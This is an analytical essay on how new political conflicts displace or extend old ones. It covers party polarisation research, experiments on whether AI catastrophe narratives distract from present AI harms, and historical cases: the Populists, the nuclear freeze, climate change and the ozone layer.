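The political scientists Layman and Carsey (2002), in *Party Polarization and Party Structuring of Policy Attitudes*, argued that new conflicts in the United States had been added to old ones without replacing them, a pattern they called conflict extension. Using three sets of national election surveys that had questioned the same people more than once, they found that Democratic and Republican voters were growing further apart on cultural, racial and social welfare issues at the same time. The conventional view in their field was that growing party conflict on one set of issues leads to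 a decline on another.

Layman and colleagues returned to the question in 2010 with a longer run of data. They traced the expectation of displacement to an assumption that activists never change their minds. If opinions on abortion and taxes are fixed and unrelated, a party that takes a hard line against abortion attracts people who oppose abortion, whatever they think about taxes, and loses people who disagree. Its activists then become more alike on abortion and more mixed on taxes. If the other party takes the opposite position on abortion, the gap between the parties widens on abortion and narrows on taxes, as Schattschneider would predict.

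Another explanation is that some activists change their minds. Reforms in the 1970s opened presidential nominations to primaries and caucuses, where people with strong views on particular issues have more influence. This gave candidates who lacked support among a party's existing activists a reason to bring in new ones. George McGovern did this with young opponents of the Vietnam War in 1972, and Ronald Reagan's strategists did it with evangelical Christians before 1980. Once a party contains several such groups, anyone who wants its nomination has to satisfy all of them. George H. W. Bush supported abortion rights when he sought the Republican nomination in 1980 and opposed abortion when he won it in 1988. Loyal activists who had joined for other reasons then moved towards the new position too.

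Layman and colleagues tested this with surveys of delegates to the parties' national conventions and other campaign activists from 1972 to 2004. They scored each person's answers on social welfare, race and culture from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), then measured the distance between the average Democratic activist and the average Republican activist. In 1972 the two parties' activists were already far apart on welfare and race but much closer on cultural questions such as abortion. The cultural gap grew rapidly until 1988, while the gaps on welfare and race did not shrink. After 1988 all three grew.

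Layman and colleagues advised some caution about comparisons over time because the questions varied from survey to survey. On one question about government that they could compare directly, the gap grew from 0.33 in 1988 to 0.41 in 2004. Response rates among delegates were also low, at 39 percent in 2000 and about a fifth for the online survey in 2004.

A survey of the same activists at two dates gives better evidence of conversion. In *How our partisan loyalties are driving polarization*, Carsey and Layman (2014) studied delegates who took part in both the 1992 and 2000 campaigns. The parties moved apart on all six issues they examined: abortion, government services, health insurance, welfare spending, programmes to help African Americans, and defence. They attributed most of the overall divergence between the parties' delegates to people who stayed and adjusted their views rather than to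 newcomers. This is striking because party activists hold some of the strongest opinions on these subjects and might be expected to leave before they changed their minds.

Ordinary voters did something similar over a much shorter period. Among people who were interviewed in both January and October 2008 and kept the same party, Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on government medical care and on taxes for high incomes, especially those strongly attached to their party. In a 2012 survey, Carsey and Layman found that people's opinions on abortion and social welfare were essentially unrelated unless they knew that Republicans were to the right of Democrats on both. People who knew this had much more consistent views on the two issues, but only if they identified with a party. A view on abortion doesn't logically imply a view on health insurance, and voters seem to have learned from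 the parties that the two go together.

*The Rise of Partisanship and the Expansion of Partisan Conflict* contrasts its findings with Schattschneider's argument and concludes that economic, racial and cultural divides now exist side by side. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue that only some Democrats and Republicans have polarised, and that those who have did so across whole policy domains rather than one issue at a time. They add that the parties polarised at different times. Republicans did so early on race, while most Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative on it until recently.

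A new conflict may also have no effect on the parties. The British political scientist Ware (1979), in *Party*, a chapter subtitled "The 'Non-Displacement' of Conflict", argued that divisions exist on two levels, among political leaders and among the public. Citizens see the local signs of a division directly, but they can connect those signs to a wider conflict only if leaders competing for office describe it to them, which leaders do not always do. On this account, an issue can trouble many people without replacing or joining the existing party conflict, because no party has found a reason to take it up. For example, a woman might see a data centre go up near her house and have a son who lost his job to software, yet find no party that connects the two grievances.

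### What a defender of Schattschneider can answer

Schattschneider argued in 1957 that a conflict can become important only if inconsistent conflicts are subordinated. The American divides on welfare, race and culture stopped being inconsistent once the same people were on the same side of all three. Schattschneider also listed a tie to parallel divides among the conditions for an issue's success. On this reading, conflict extension occurs when a new issue meets that condition, and displacement occurs when it doesn't.

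This answer has some force, but it leaves out how the lines of conflict became parallel. They were not parallel in 1972, at least among activists. They became parallel because candidates and activists worked to align them and because loyal partisans changed their opinions. Schattschneider thought people had to choose between conflicts that divided them along different lines, but here people changed the lines. This contradicts his unqualified claim in 1960 that it is impossible to keep an old conflict while cultivating a new one.

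A better defence of the theory is that the conflict between the parties displaced disagreements that cut across party lines, along with the unusual alliances those disagreements had made possible. This happened when a Republican activist who favoured abortion rights came round to the party's position, or a Democrat who opposed abortion fell silent. In Schattschneider's terms, these people wanted their party to win more than they wanted their own view on abortion to prevail. This version of the theory is more worrying for any issue with supporters in both parties, since such an issue also cuts across party lines.

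The defender could also object to the measure. The distance between two parties' average opinions shows how much they disagree, but Schattschneider was writing about which disagreement decides elections. Two parties can be far apart on ten subjects and fight a campaign about one. Layman and colleagues did not measure what the delegates thought the parties were fighting about, and the research on attention suggests that voters could not have kept all ten subjects in mind. The two bodies of research are therefore compatible, since parties can disagree about many subjects at once while the public can follow only a few at a time.

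### Does talk of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms?

Some researchers who study the harm that AI already does have made a complaint similar to Schattschneider's warning about flank attacks. They see AI catastrophe as a larger, irrelevant conflict that draws the audience away from a real one. In 2023 Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called fearmongering about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, "not constructive", and asked for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post piece from a week later. The critics in that piece thought that claims of an AI apocalypse "sound closer to a religion than research" and that the people who make them obsess over one kind of catastrophe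 and ignore others.

The complaint that speculation about future AI distracts from present problems is older than ChatGPT. When Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* in 2016 of a blind spot in AI research, the worry that misguided fears would divert resources was already part of the debate. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that talk about speculative future systems suits technology companies because it turns attention away from harms their products already cause. Academics interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a milder version of the complaint. One arts and humanities scholar said that the vivid thought experiments in popular books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which does not mean that the greatest risk lies there.

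This charge contains several claims, and some may be true even if others are false. One is that stories about catastrophe make people more afraid of catastrophe. Another is that they make people less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. A third is that editors, funders and legislators give present harms less space, money and time as a result.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claims about ordinary people's concern in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its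 immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Compared with the control group, the same headlines had the following effects on ratings of immediate harms. Dashes mark effects that Hoes and Gilardi do not report.

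| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it counts against the critics, since the catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June experiment is consistent with a fall in perceived impact of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. If catastrophe headlines do reduce concern about present harms, the reduction from a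 single reading is small.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability, but rated their impact similarly. Schattschneider's theory requires a measure of intensity taken before the contest, and these ratings are only a rough substitute. They also date from early 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, if the stronger concern displaces the weaker one, the ratings suggest that concern about present harms is more likely to displace concern about catastrophe than the reverse.

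The experiments have considerable limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, while the critics were complaining about years of coverage. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between risks, so someone could give catastrophe an eight and misinformation a nine. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks in some of the experiments, which would force a choice, but their test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

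Most importantly, a survey measures stated concern, while the critics' charge is strongest when applied to legislative time. Committees have a fixed number of hearing days, and agencies have fixed budgets. Zhu quotes the observation that politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time. In the pandemic studies, attention to climate change fell by half while concern held steady, so concern about AI's present harms could also hold steady while legislators hear much less about them. Testing that part of the charge would require counting hearings, bills, grants and column inches on both subjects over several years to see whether one fell when the other rose.

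Critics have not shown that new conflicts push out old ones. One partial count comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-running show with many guests from the AI industry. Existential risk accounted for 209 of them, jobs for 120 and AI's effect on human relationships for 98. On that show, at least, existential risk had not driven out the other two subjects, though a single podcast is a poor guide to what a legislature takes up.

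Catastrophe did stand out for the amount of conflict. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by different speakers, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk, compared with 37 percent for jobs and 26 percent for relationships. They found that the disagreement about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from different values. Disagreement that sharp provides the drama a public arena needs. It may also be what the critics noticed when they said that catastrophe took up too much of the conversation.

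People who want to prevent a catastrophe have reason to ask the reverse question, whether stories about lost jobs or deepfakes reduce concern about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could answer it, since one group read only about immediate harms, but their article reports only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

Nearly all of this evidence on attention and worry, including the experiments on AI, concerns crowding out, and it suggests that this happens much more readily in newscasts and conversation than in people's opinions. The surveys of delegates and voters concern capture, and they show that partisans will take on a new issue without dropping the old ones and that many will change their own views to fit. Change of remedy is the form these researchers tested least. Hilgartner and Bosk expected successive waves of problem definitions as people compete to keep their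 causes in public view, and a new definition often brings a new remedy. Testing whether that happens requires following particular demands over years and comparing what their first supporters asked for with what they got.

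## Earlier cases: the Populists, the nuclear freeze, the ozone layer and climate change

Of the four campaigns described here, all of which reached a mass audience in the United States, only the one to protect the ozone layer got roughly what it asked for. In the 1890s farmers asked for cheaper credit and public control of the railroads. In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze movement asked for a halt to the arms race. Atmospheric scientists asked for limits on the gases that destroy the ozone layer and, later, on the gases that warm the planet.

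### The Populists and free silver

Schattschneider gave the Populists only a few lines. The split between their western and southern branches had nothing to do with farm debt. He thought it preserved the one-party rule of the Bourbons, the conservative Democrats who ran the South, and let the right wing of the Republican Party dominate the North and West.

The Populists, or People's Party, grew out of farmers' organisations in the cotton and wheat states. Their Omaha Platform of 1892 called for government ownership of the railroads, a graduated income tax, federal loans against stored crops, and more money in circulation, partly through the coinage of silver. The platform was much broader than the demand of a single-issue campaign, but it came from farmers, who had little influence in either major party.

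The Populists built their own audience. W. W. Norton's *The Populist Challenge* describes their pamphlets, more than 1,000 local newspapers, and speakers who toured the plains and the small towns of the South. In 1892 their presidential candidate, James Weaver, won more than a million votes, or 8.5 percent of the total. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Plight of Farmers and the Rise of Populism*, the party also elected four governors, fifteen members of Congress and 345 state legislators.

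The Populist coalition brought together farmers from both sides of the Civil War, a generation after it ended. Most white farmers in the South were Democrats and many in the West were Republicans, so joining the Populists meant leaving the party of their side in the war. The movement's organisers preached reconciliation between the regions. Race also divided the southern branch. Tom Watson, a Georgia Populist, appeared with Black speakers and promised "to wipe out the color line", and when whites threatened to lynch a Black Populist preacher he rallied armed supporters, according to a textbook from Macmillan. Watson later supported taking the vote away from Black Georgians.

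Historians broadly agree with Schattschneider that region and race weakened the Populists, but they describe a different sequence of events, much of which began inside the movement. Free silver, the unlimited coinage of silver, appealed to indebted farmers because it would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay, and to western mine owners because they had silver to sell. InHeritage's *Sold Out* describes how silver overshadowed the rest of the platform as the movement spread to the mining states and won offices on the northern plains by allying with Democrats. It quotes the historian John Hicks, who wrote that the free-silver Populist "took seriously only the plank that he favored". Lawrence Goodwyn, writing in the 1970s, treated the silver campaign as a shadow of the original movement.

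The regional split followed from these alliances. In the West, Populists won by joining the Democrats against the Republicans. In several southern states they joined the Republicans against the Democrats, and in 1894 a coalition of the two parties swept the offices of North Carolina, according to Brewminate. In the summer of 1896 William Jennings Bryan won the Democratic presidential nomination on a free-silver platform, hoping to fuse the People's Party into his own, according to W. W. Norton's *Populism and Mainstream Politics*. Populists in Nebraska could accept this easily, but those in Georgia had to join the party they had spent four years fighting, sometimes at the risk of their lives. The Populists nominated Bryan anyway, with Watson in place of the Democrats' candidate for vice-president. Bryan lost, and the People's Party never recovered.

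Silver replaced the Populist platform as the remedy for farmers' grievances, which stayed prominent. The two major parties then took over the issue, and silver became the dividing line between them. Schattschneider was right that the movement broke along regional lines, but he overstates the role of its enemies, because many of the people who shifted the line of conflict were Populists who wanted to win elections.

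His account also omits the force that stopped many people from voting safely, and so from choosing one conflict over another. Southern Democrats stuffed ballot boxes and terrorised voters, and over the following decade they wrote laws that kept most Black men and many poor white men from voting.

Some of the Populists' demands became law after their movement ended. The United States adopted a federal income tax and the direct election of senators in 1913, and federal farm loans three years later. Politicians in the major parties enacted these measures for a much wider constituency. The country never adopted lasting government ownership of the railroads, one of the Populists' most radical demands.

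### How the nuclear freeze won its audience

Some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began appealing to the public in 1945. The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that broad concern faded after a few years, when people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. This is the kind of crowding out that Schattschneider feared most, since the rivalry that displaced the scientists' worry was also the main reason for the weapons.

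Schattschneider argued that the losers in a conflict gain by bringing in new participants, and Meyer uses this point to explain why nuclear policy kept returning to public debate. Experts who disagree with the policy usually trust that officials will at least hear them, so they stay inside the system. When they lose that trust they turn to the public, which Meyer thinks shows desperation more than faith in democracy. By 1980 many arms-control experts had lost it. The Senate had not ratified the latest treaty with the Soviet Union, and President Carter had approved a strategy that included limited nuclear war.

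Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons by itself. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1980) proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze would keep the two sides about equal, as they were then, so supporters could answer the objection that they wanted America to disarm alone.

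Local campaigners tested the idea of a nuclear freeze in November 1980 by putting it on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. One of the organisers told WGBH, in *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, that they first called it a moratorium and later changed the word because "freeze" was a better term. The measure won 59 percent of the vote. According to the historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election that day.

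Reagan then enlarged the audience by accident. His administration raised military spending, and some of its members talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In September 1981, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found 60 percent in favour of a freeze, although 43 percent had not heard of the campaign for one. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright 2022), a review of Maar's later book, puts public support for the freeze at 70 percent or more.

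In the autumn of 1982, by Maar's count, nine states voted on freeze measures and all but Arizona approved them. Cortright counts ten states and the District of Columbia, with the same exception. The campaign group Nukewatch estimates that about 18 million people voted on the question nationwide and that 60 percent said yes. Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* gives 66 percent in New Jersey, and *Oregon awaits the freeze* (Michele Matassa, 1982) reported 61.5 percent in Oregon. In California, Reagan's home state, the vote was only 52 to 48 in favor.

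On the same day, Californians elected the Republican Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the US Senate. A referendum let people with conflicting loyalties vote for both the freeze and a politician who opposed it. But the measures were advisory, and Oregon's required the governor to write to the president. To get an actual freeze, the movement needed Congress and the White House, and in those elections its supporters could not separate the freeze from everything else the candidates stood for.

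### Moscow, abortion and the shield in space

Opponents tried to make the freeze a question about loyalty. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative organiser, called it anti-American. Jerry Falwell, the leader of the Moral Majority, bought newspaper advertisements that mocked "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers". In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the movement. The following March, in his "evil empire" speech to evangelical Christians, he said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires".

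The charge had a limited effect while the movement was growing. A few weeks after Reagan made it, the measures passed, and a Gallup poll found evangelicals in favour of a freeze by more than three to one. Cortright credits the proposal's call for a freeze by both sides, which made it hard to present supporters as pro-Soviet. In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and Maar thinks support began to wane as Americans grew more distrustful of Moscow.

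The White House papers that Maar found show officials thinking about displacement in almost the same terms as Schattschneider. In April 1982 an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze was likely to capture public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". He advised against deriding its supporters, because many backed it on moral grounds. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration should adopt the word "freeze" itself, because otherwise the administration would never win over a significant part of the movement.

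In late 1982, America's Catholic bishops were preparing a statement against the arms race, and Republicans had just lost ground with Catholic voters. In an anonymous letter that circulated in the administration that December, the writer urged the White House to respond indirectly by pushing the issue of abortion. The writer pointed out that the bishops were divided over whether abortion or nuclear weapons mattered more. The bishops and President Reagan agreed on abortion, so an argument about it would put them on the same side. In August, a Catholic audience in Hartford had applauded Reagan loudly on abortion but only mildly on nuclear deterrence.

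Congress meanwhile changed the demand itself. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced a rival resolution for a freeze at equal and sharply reduced levels. Since the administration held that the Soviets were ahead, this version would have let the United States keep building until the two sides were equal. Members of Congress could now support a freeze while opposing the one the movement wanted.

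The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 to 9 in June 1982, with seven Republicans in favour (The Christian Science Monitor, *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*). On 5 August the full House voted 204 to 202 for a Republican substitute that supported negotiated reductions instead (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). After the midterm elections strengthened the Democrats, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983.

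By then the resolution required very little. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* shows that it left American and Soviet negotiators to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. It allowed each side to replace weapons one for one and did not stop the United States from modernising its arsenal in the meantime. Reagan's supporters also added a late amendment under which any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The debate took more than 40 hours over seven weeks, and both sides claimed victory, as Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported.

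The vote was also becoming partisan. Most of the opponents were Republicans, and the Illinois delegation split exactly along party lines, according to Illinois Periodicals Online. On 24 May, less than three weeks after the House had backed a freeze, Reagan thanked its members for supporting the Scowcroft Commission's recommendations (Reagan Library, 1983). These included deploying the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. On 31 October the Senate set aside Kennedy's version of the freeze by 58 to 40 (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

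On 23 March 1983, during the House debate, Reagan made his most effective move by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield to destroy incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended missile defence to him in July 1982 as "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that a satellite-based defence would turn the movement "inside out". Schattschneider had used the same phrase to describe how the power of irrelevance affects political alignments.

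With the missile shield, Reagan accepted the freeze movement's premise that living under the threat of nuclear war was intolerable, but offered a different way to end that threat. People who feared nuclear war no longer had to oppose the president. When ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to nearly 100 million viewers in November 1983, his communications director proposed responding that the way to prevent such a war was to support Reagan's policies. Missile defence also appealed to Reagan personally, so its usefulness against the freeze was probably not his only motive.

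### What ended the freeze movement, and what followed it

All the major Democratic presidential candidates endorsed the freeze in 1984, but the nominee, Walter Mondale, didn't make arms control a central issue. Reagan opposed a freeze, though he now said that a nuclear war "cannot be won, and must never be fought". He carried 49 states, so many people who wanted a freeze must have voted for him.

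Maar blames the nuclear freeze movement's decline on missile defence and on the movement's shift from local organising to national politics, where politicians could praise a freeze and then vote for the MX missile. Cortright, who led one of the main disarmament groups of the 1980s, thinks Maar overstates the defeat. Membership in the allied groups kept rising after 1984, and a parallel campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50.

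Meyer's explanation doesn't depend on a rival issue. He argues that movements form around a simple demand, and that people stop marching once the government appears able to manage the problem. Reagan's softer language and his return to negotiations made the demand less urgent, although he had not granted it. In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) attributed this to the design of American political institutions, which absorb and divide their critics. According to a less sympathetic account on the publisher Macmillan's website, the freeze was easy to co-opt and national leaders did not have to concede much because the movement had no militant wing capable of direct action.

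A campaigner would draw different conclusions from these accounts. If missile defence and the Democrats' lukewarm adoption of the freeze defeated it, its leaders should have stayed out of party politics for longer. They had planned to organise locally for several years before asking for legislation, but Cortright says members of Congress forced them to act sooner by introducing resolutions. If Meyer is right, the audience would have lost interest once negotiations resumed, whatever the leaders did, and the better measure of the movement is what the government did to calm that audience.

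The government did a lot to limit nuclear weapons. *Disarmament Movements in the United States* notes that by 1985 the United States was negotiating with the Soviet Union on several levels, although NATO had gone ahead with new missiles in Europe. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A 1991 treaty cut long-range arsenals, and in 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests. The treaties went further than a freeze by reducing the number of weapons, but unlike a freeze they let both countries build new designs.

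Cortright and Meyer credit the movement with part of this. Meyer argues that by pushing Reagan back to arms control, it gave Gorbachev room for his reforms. Other historians attribute the change to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The memos Maar cites show that the White House took the movement very seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it changed the American negotiating position. Without Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, the talks might have produced little however many people had marched.

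### How climate change acquired two sides

Climate change reached a mass audience in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. This led to demands that governments limit emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. Neither party was identified with the issue. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to act on it, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty.

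In 1998 Gallup found that a little under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans thought so, and by 2010 about 70 percent and 30 percent did. The gap grew from almost nothing to around 40 points in twelve years, while the scientific evidence became stronger. In January 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 78 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans considered climate change a top priority for the president and Congress.

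Most people cannot judge climate science for themselves, and *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that in such cases voters rely on shortcuts, above all their own party's position. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) found a different pattern from the one this suggests, in which Republican leaders denied the problem and their voters followed. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They then used software to measure news coverage over the same period, including messages from politicians of each party, and examined which parts of the coverage tracked changes in opinion.

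Cues from Democratic politicians were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, including among Republicans. These cues came before the changes in opinion, Merkley and Stecula wrote in a passage quoted by ZME Science (2020). When prominent Democrats talked about the danger of climate change, Republicans became more doubtful of it. Merkley and Stecula call this out-group cue taking, in which people learn what to think from the side they oppose. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, because a pattern over time cannot establish cause on its own.

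The finding suggests that the politicians who did most to publicise climate change may also have turned half the country against the message. The most famous of them, Al Gore, had been a Democratic vice-president and presidential candidate. But it is hard to separate the effects of several influences that rose together using only 29 years of annual figures, and participants recruited through an online marketplace for odd jobs differ from the general public.

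Merkley and Stecula also used their results to dispute the better-known explanation, that the fossil fuel industry and conservative groups misled the public. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they argued that there is relatively little evidence that the misinformation reached the public directly or influenced it much. A defender of the older view can answer that industry money and conservative think tanks could have worked indirectly, by discouraging Republican politicians from endorsing climate science. Republican voters would then have heard the message mainly from Democrats, which is the pattern Merkley and Stecula found.

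Michael Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) helps to separate the effect of party cues from that of a general distrust of science. American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both climate change and evolution. Exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians seldom argue about.

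Scholars also disagree about whether such a division is permanent. Some hold the intrinsic view, that climate beliefs have become part of people's political identity and the two sides keep moving apart. Others hold the instrumental view, that politicians stir up the division when it suits them. A 2025 article by the sociologist Dana Fisher and colleagues compared these views using material from Congress and media coverage in North Carolina, Ohio, Nevada and Florida from 2013 to 2017. According to American University's *Dana Fisher, Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, polarisation rose and fell, often as different people entered or left the debate. Elections and policy battles drove it more than natural disasters or international climate talks did, which supports the instrumental view.

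Their result covers politicians and others who spoke publicly, over only a few years. The polls do not contradict it, because voters' opinions could keep diverging while public argument rose and fell. If the instrumental view is right, capture lasts only while somebody finds it useful, and a quiet period might give supporters in the other party a chance to return.

The original demand for limits on emissions failed in Congress. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions by 219 to 212, with only eight Republican votes, although the Republican presidential candidate had proposed a cap the year before. The Senate never voted on the bill. In 2022 Democrats passed a large climate law without a single Republican vote, using subsidies for clean energy instead of a cap. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of those subsidies. Because the issue had become partisan, Democrats changed the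 remedy, and even the new one was insecure.

### Why the ozone layer escaped

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, were destroying the layer. Newspapers and television covered the story, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Interest then faded until 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The press called it a hole, and television showed satellite images of it.

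In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 the following March, and Reagan, who had come to office promising less regulation, ratified it. Later amendments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out, and every member state of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

Ozone depletion could easily have become a partisan issue. CFC producers had spent years disputing the science. In 1987 the press reported that Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty, and the idea was widely mocked. In 1995, after Republicans had won both houses of Congress, Tom DeLay, one of their leaders in the House, introduced an unsuccessful bill to repeal the American phase-out of CFCs.

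Cost is one explanation for the difference between the ozone and climate cases. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified. He cited government estimates that Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. For Kyoto, he cited costs to the country of about $325 billion and benefits of about $12 billion. The benefit figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved a century from now, and the Kyoto estimate counts only damage avoided in the United States. But Kyoto's estimated cost was still about 15 times Montreal's, and opponents have less to organise around when a remedy is cheap.

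Industry's position supports the same conclusion. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. It already faced possible American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors, so a treaty was better for it than regulation at home. By contrast, the economies of whole regions depend on fossil fuels, and coal and oil companies had no other product of similar value to sell.

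The availability of substitutes was partly a result of the ozone campaign's success, so it explains less of that success than it first appears to. Companies developed the substitutes largely because they expected a rule. DuPont shelved most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it once limits looked probable. In 1987 nobody could yet buy a replacement for several major uses.

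Timing is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. American parties were less divided in 1987 than they later became, but this was also true of climate change in 1988, and it didn't protect that issue for long. The remedies differed in how long they took. The Senate approved the ozone treaty within three years of the news about Antarctica, and by the time DeLay attacked it, the companies had invested in replacements and wanted to keep the phase-out. Climate policy needed support through decades of elections, in which any politician could gain by taking the other side. Cost and industry's position probably mattered most, because they determined whether governments could settle an issue before a party had reason to reopen it.

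The ozone campaign is nearly a counterexample to Schattschneider's argument, but the public mostly just watched after the 1970s. Diplomats, scientists and a few companies negotiated the treaty, and no party needed the issue to win votes, so the scope of the conflict was still fairly small in 1987.

### Four cases side by side

| Case | First demand | Divide that took over | Form of displacement | What became of the demand |
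|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populists, 1890s | Cheaper credit, public railroads, income tax | Region and race, then the two major parties | Change of remedy (silver), then capture | Party collapsed; others enacted parts of the programme later |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Mutual halt to testing, production and deployment | Rivalry with the Soviet Union and party, both in part | Change of remedy (missile defence, negotiated cuts), partial capture | No freeze; arms-reduction treaties in 1987 and 1991 |
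| Climate change, since 1988 | Limits on emissions | Party | Capture, then change of remedy (subsidies) | No national cap; a 2022 law that Congress cut back in 2025 |
| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | An end to CFCs | None that lasted | None | Worldwide phase-out |

Four cases are far too few to estimate how often displacement happens, and they are not a random sample. Schattschneider picked the Populists because they suited his argument. The freeze and climate change are famous partly because they became major national conflicts, and the ozone layer is included here because it did not. Campaigns that reached a large public and won with little opposition, such as those against drunk driving, leave political scientists less to study. All four cases also took place largely in the United States, where two parties dominate and fewer parties could take up a new issue than in a parliament with eight. The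 results depend on the date at which a case is judged. The freeze looked like a complete failure in 1984, and the climate campaign looked like a success in 2022.

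## Party identity: how an issue acquires a party, and how far AI has

Climate change was not a partisan issue in the United States in 1988, but twenty years later a person's party was a good predictor of whether they thought it had begun. Campaigners who want limits on AI need to know whether their issue is becoming partisan too. Political scientists describe two ways an issue can become tied to a party, party cues and issue ownership.

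### Cues and ownership

A party cue is a signal from party leaders showing supporters which side the party is on. It lets people take a position without studying the question, and it can override what they would otherwise prefer. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which American students judged welfare proposals, some generous and some strict. When the students did not know which party backed a proposal, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When they knew, liberals tended to support whatever the Democrats supported and conservatives whatever the Republicans supported, and they believed they had judged the proposal on its merits.

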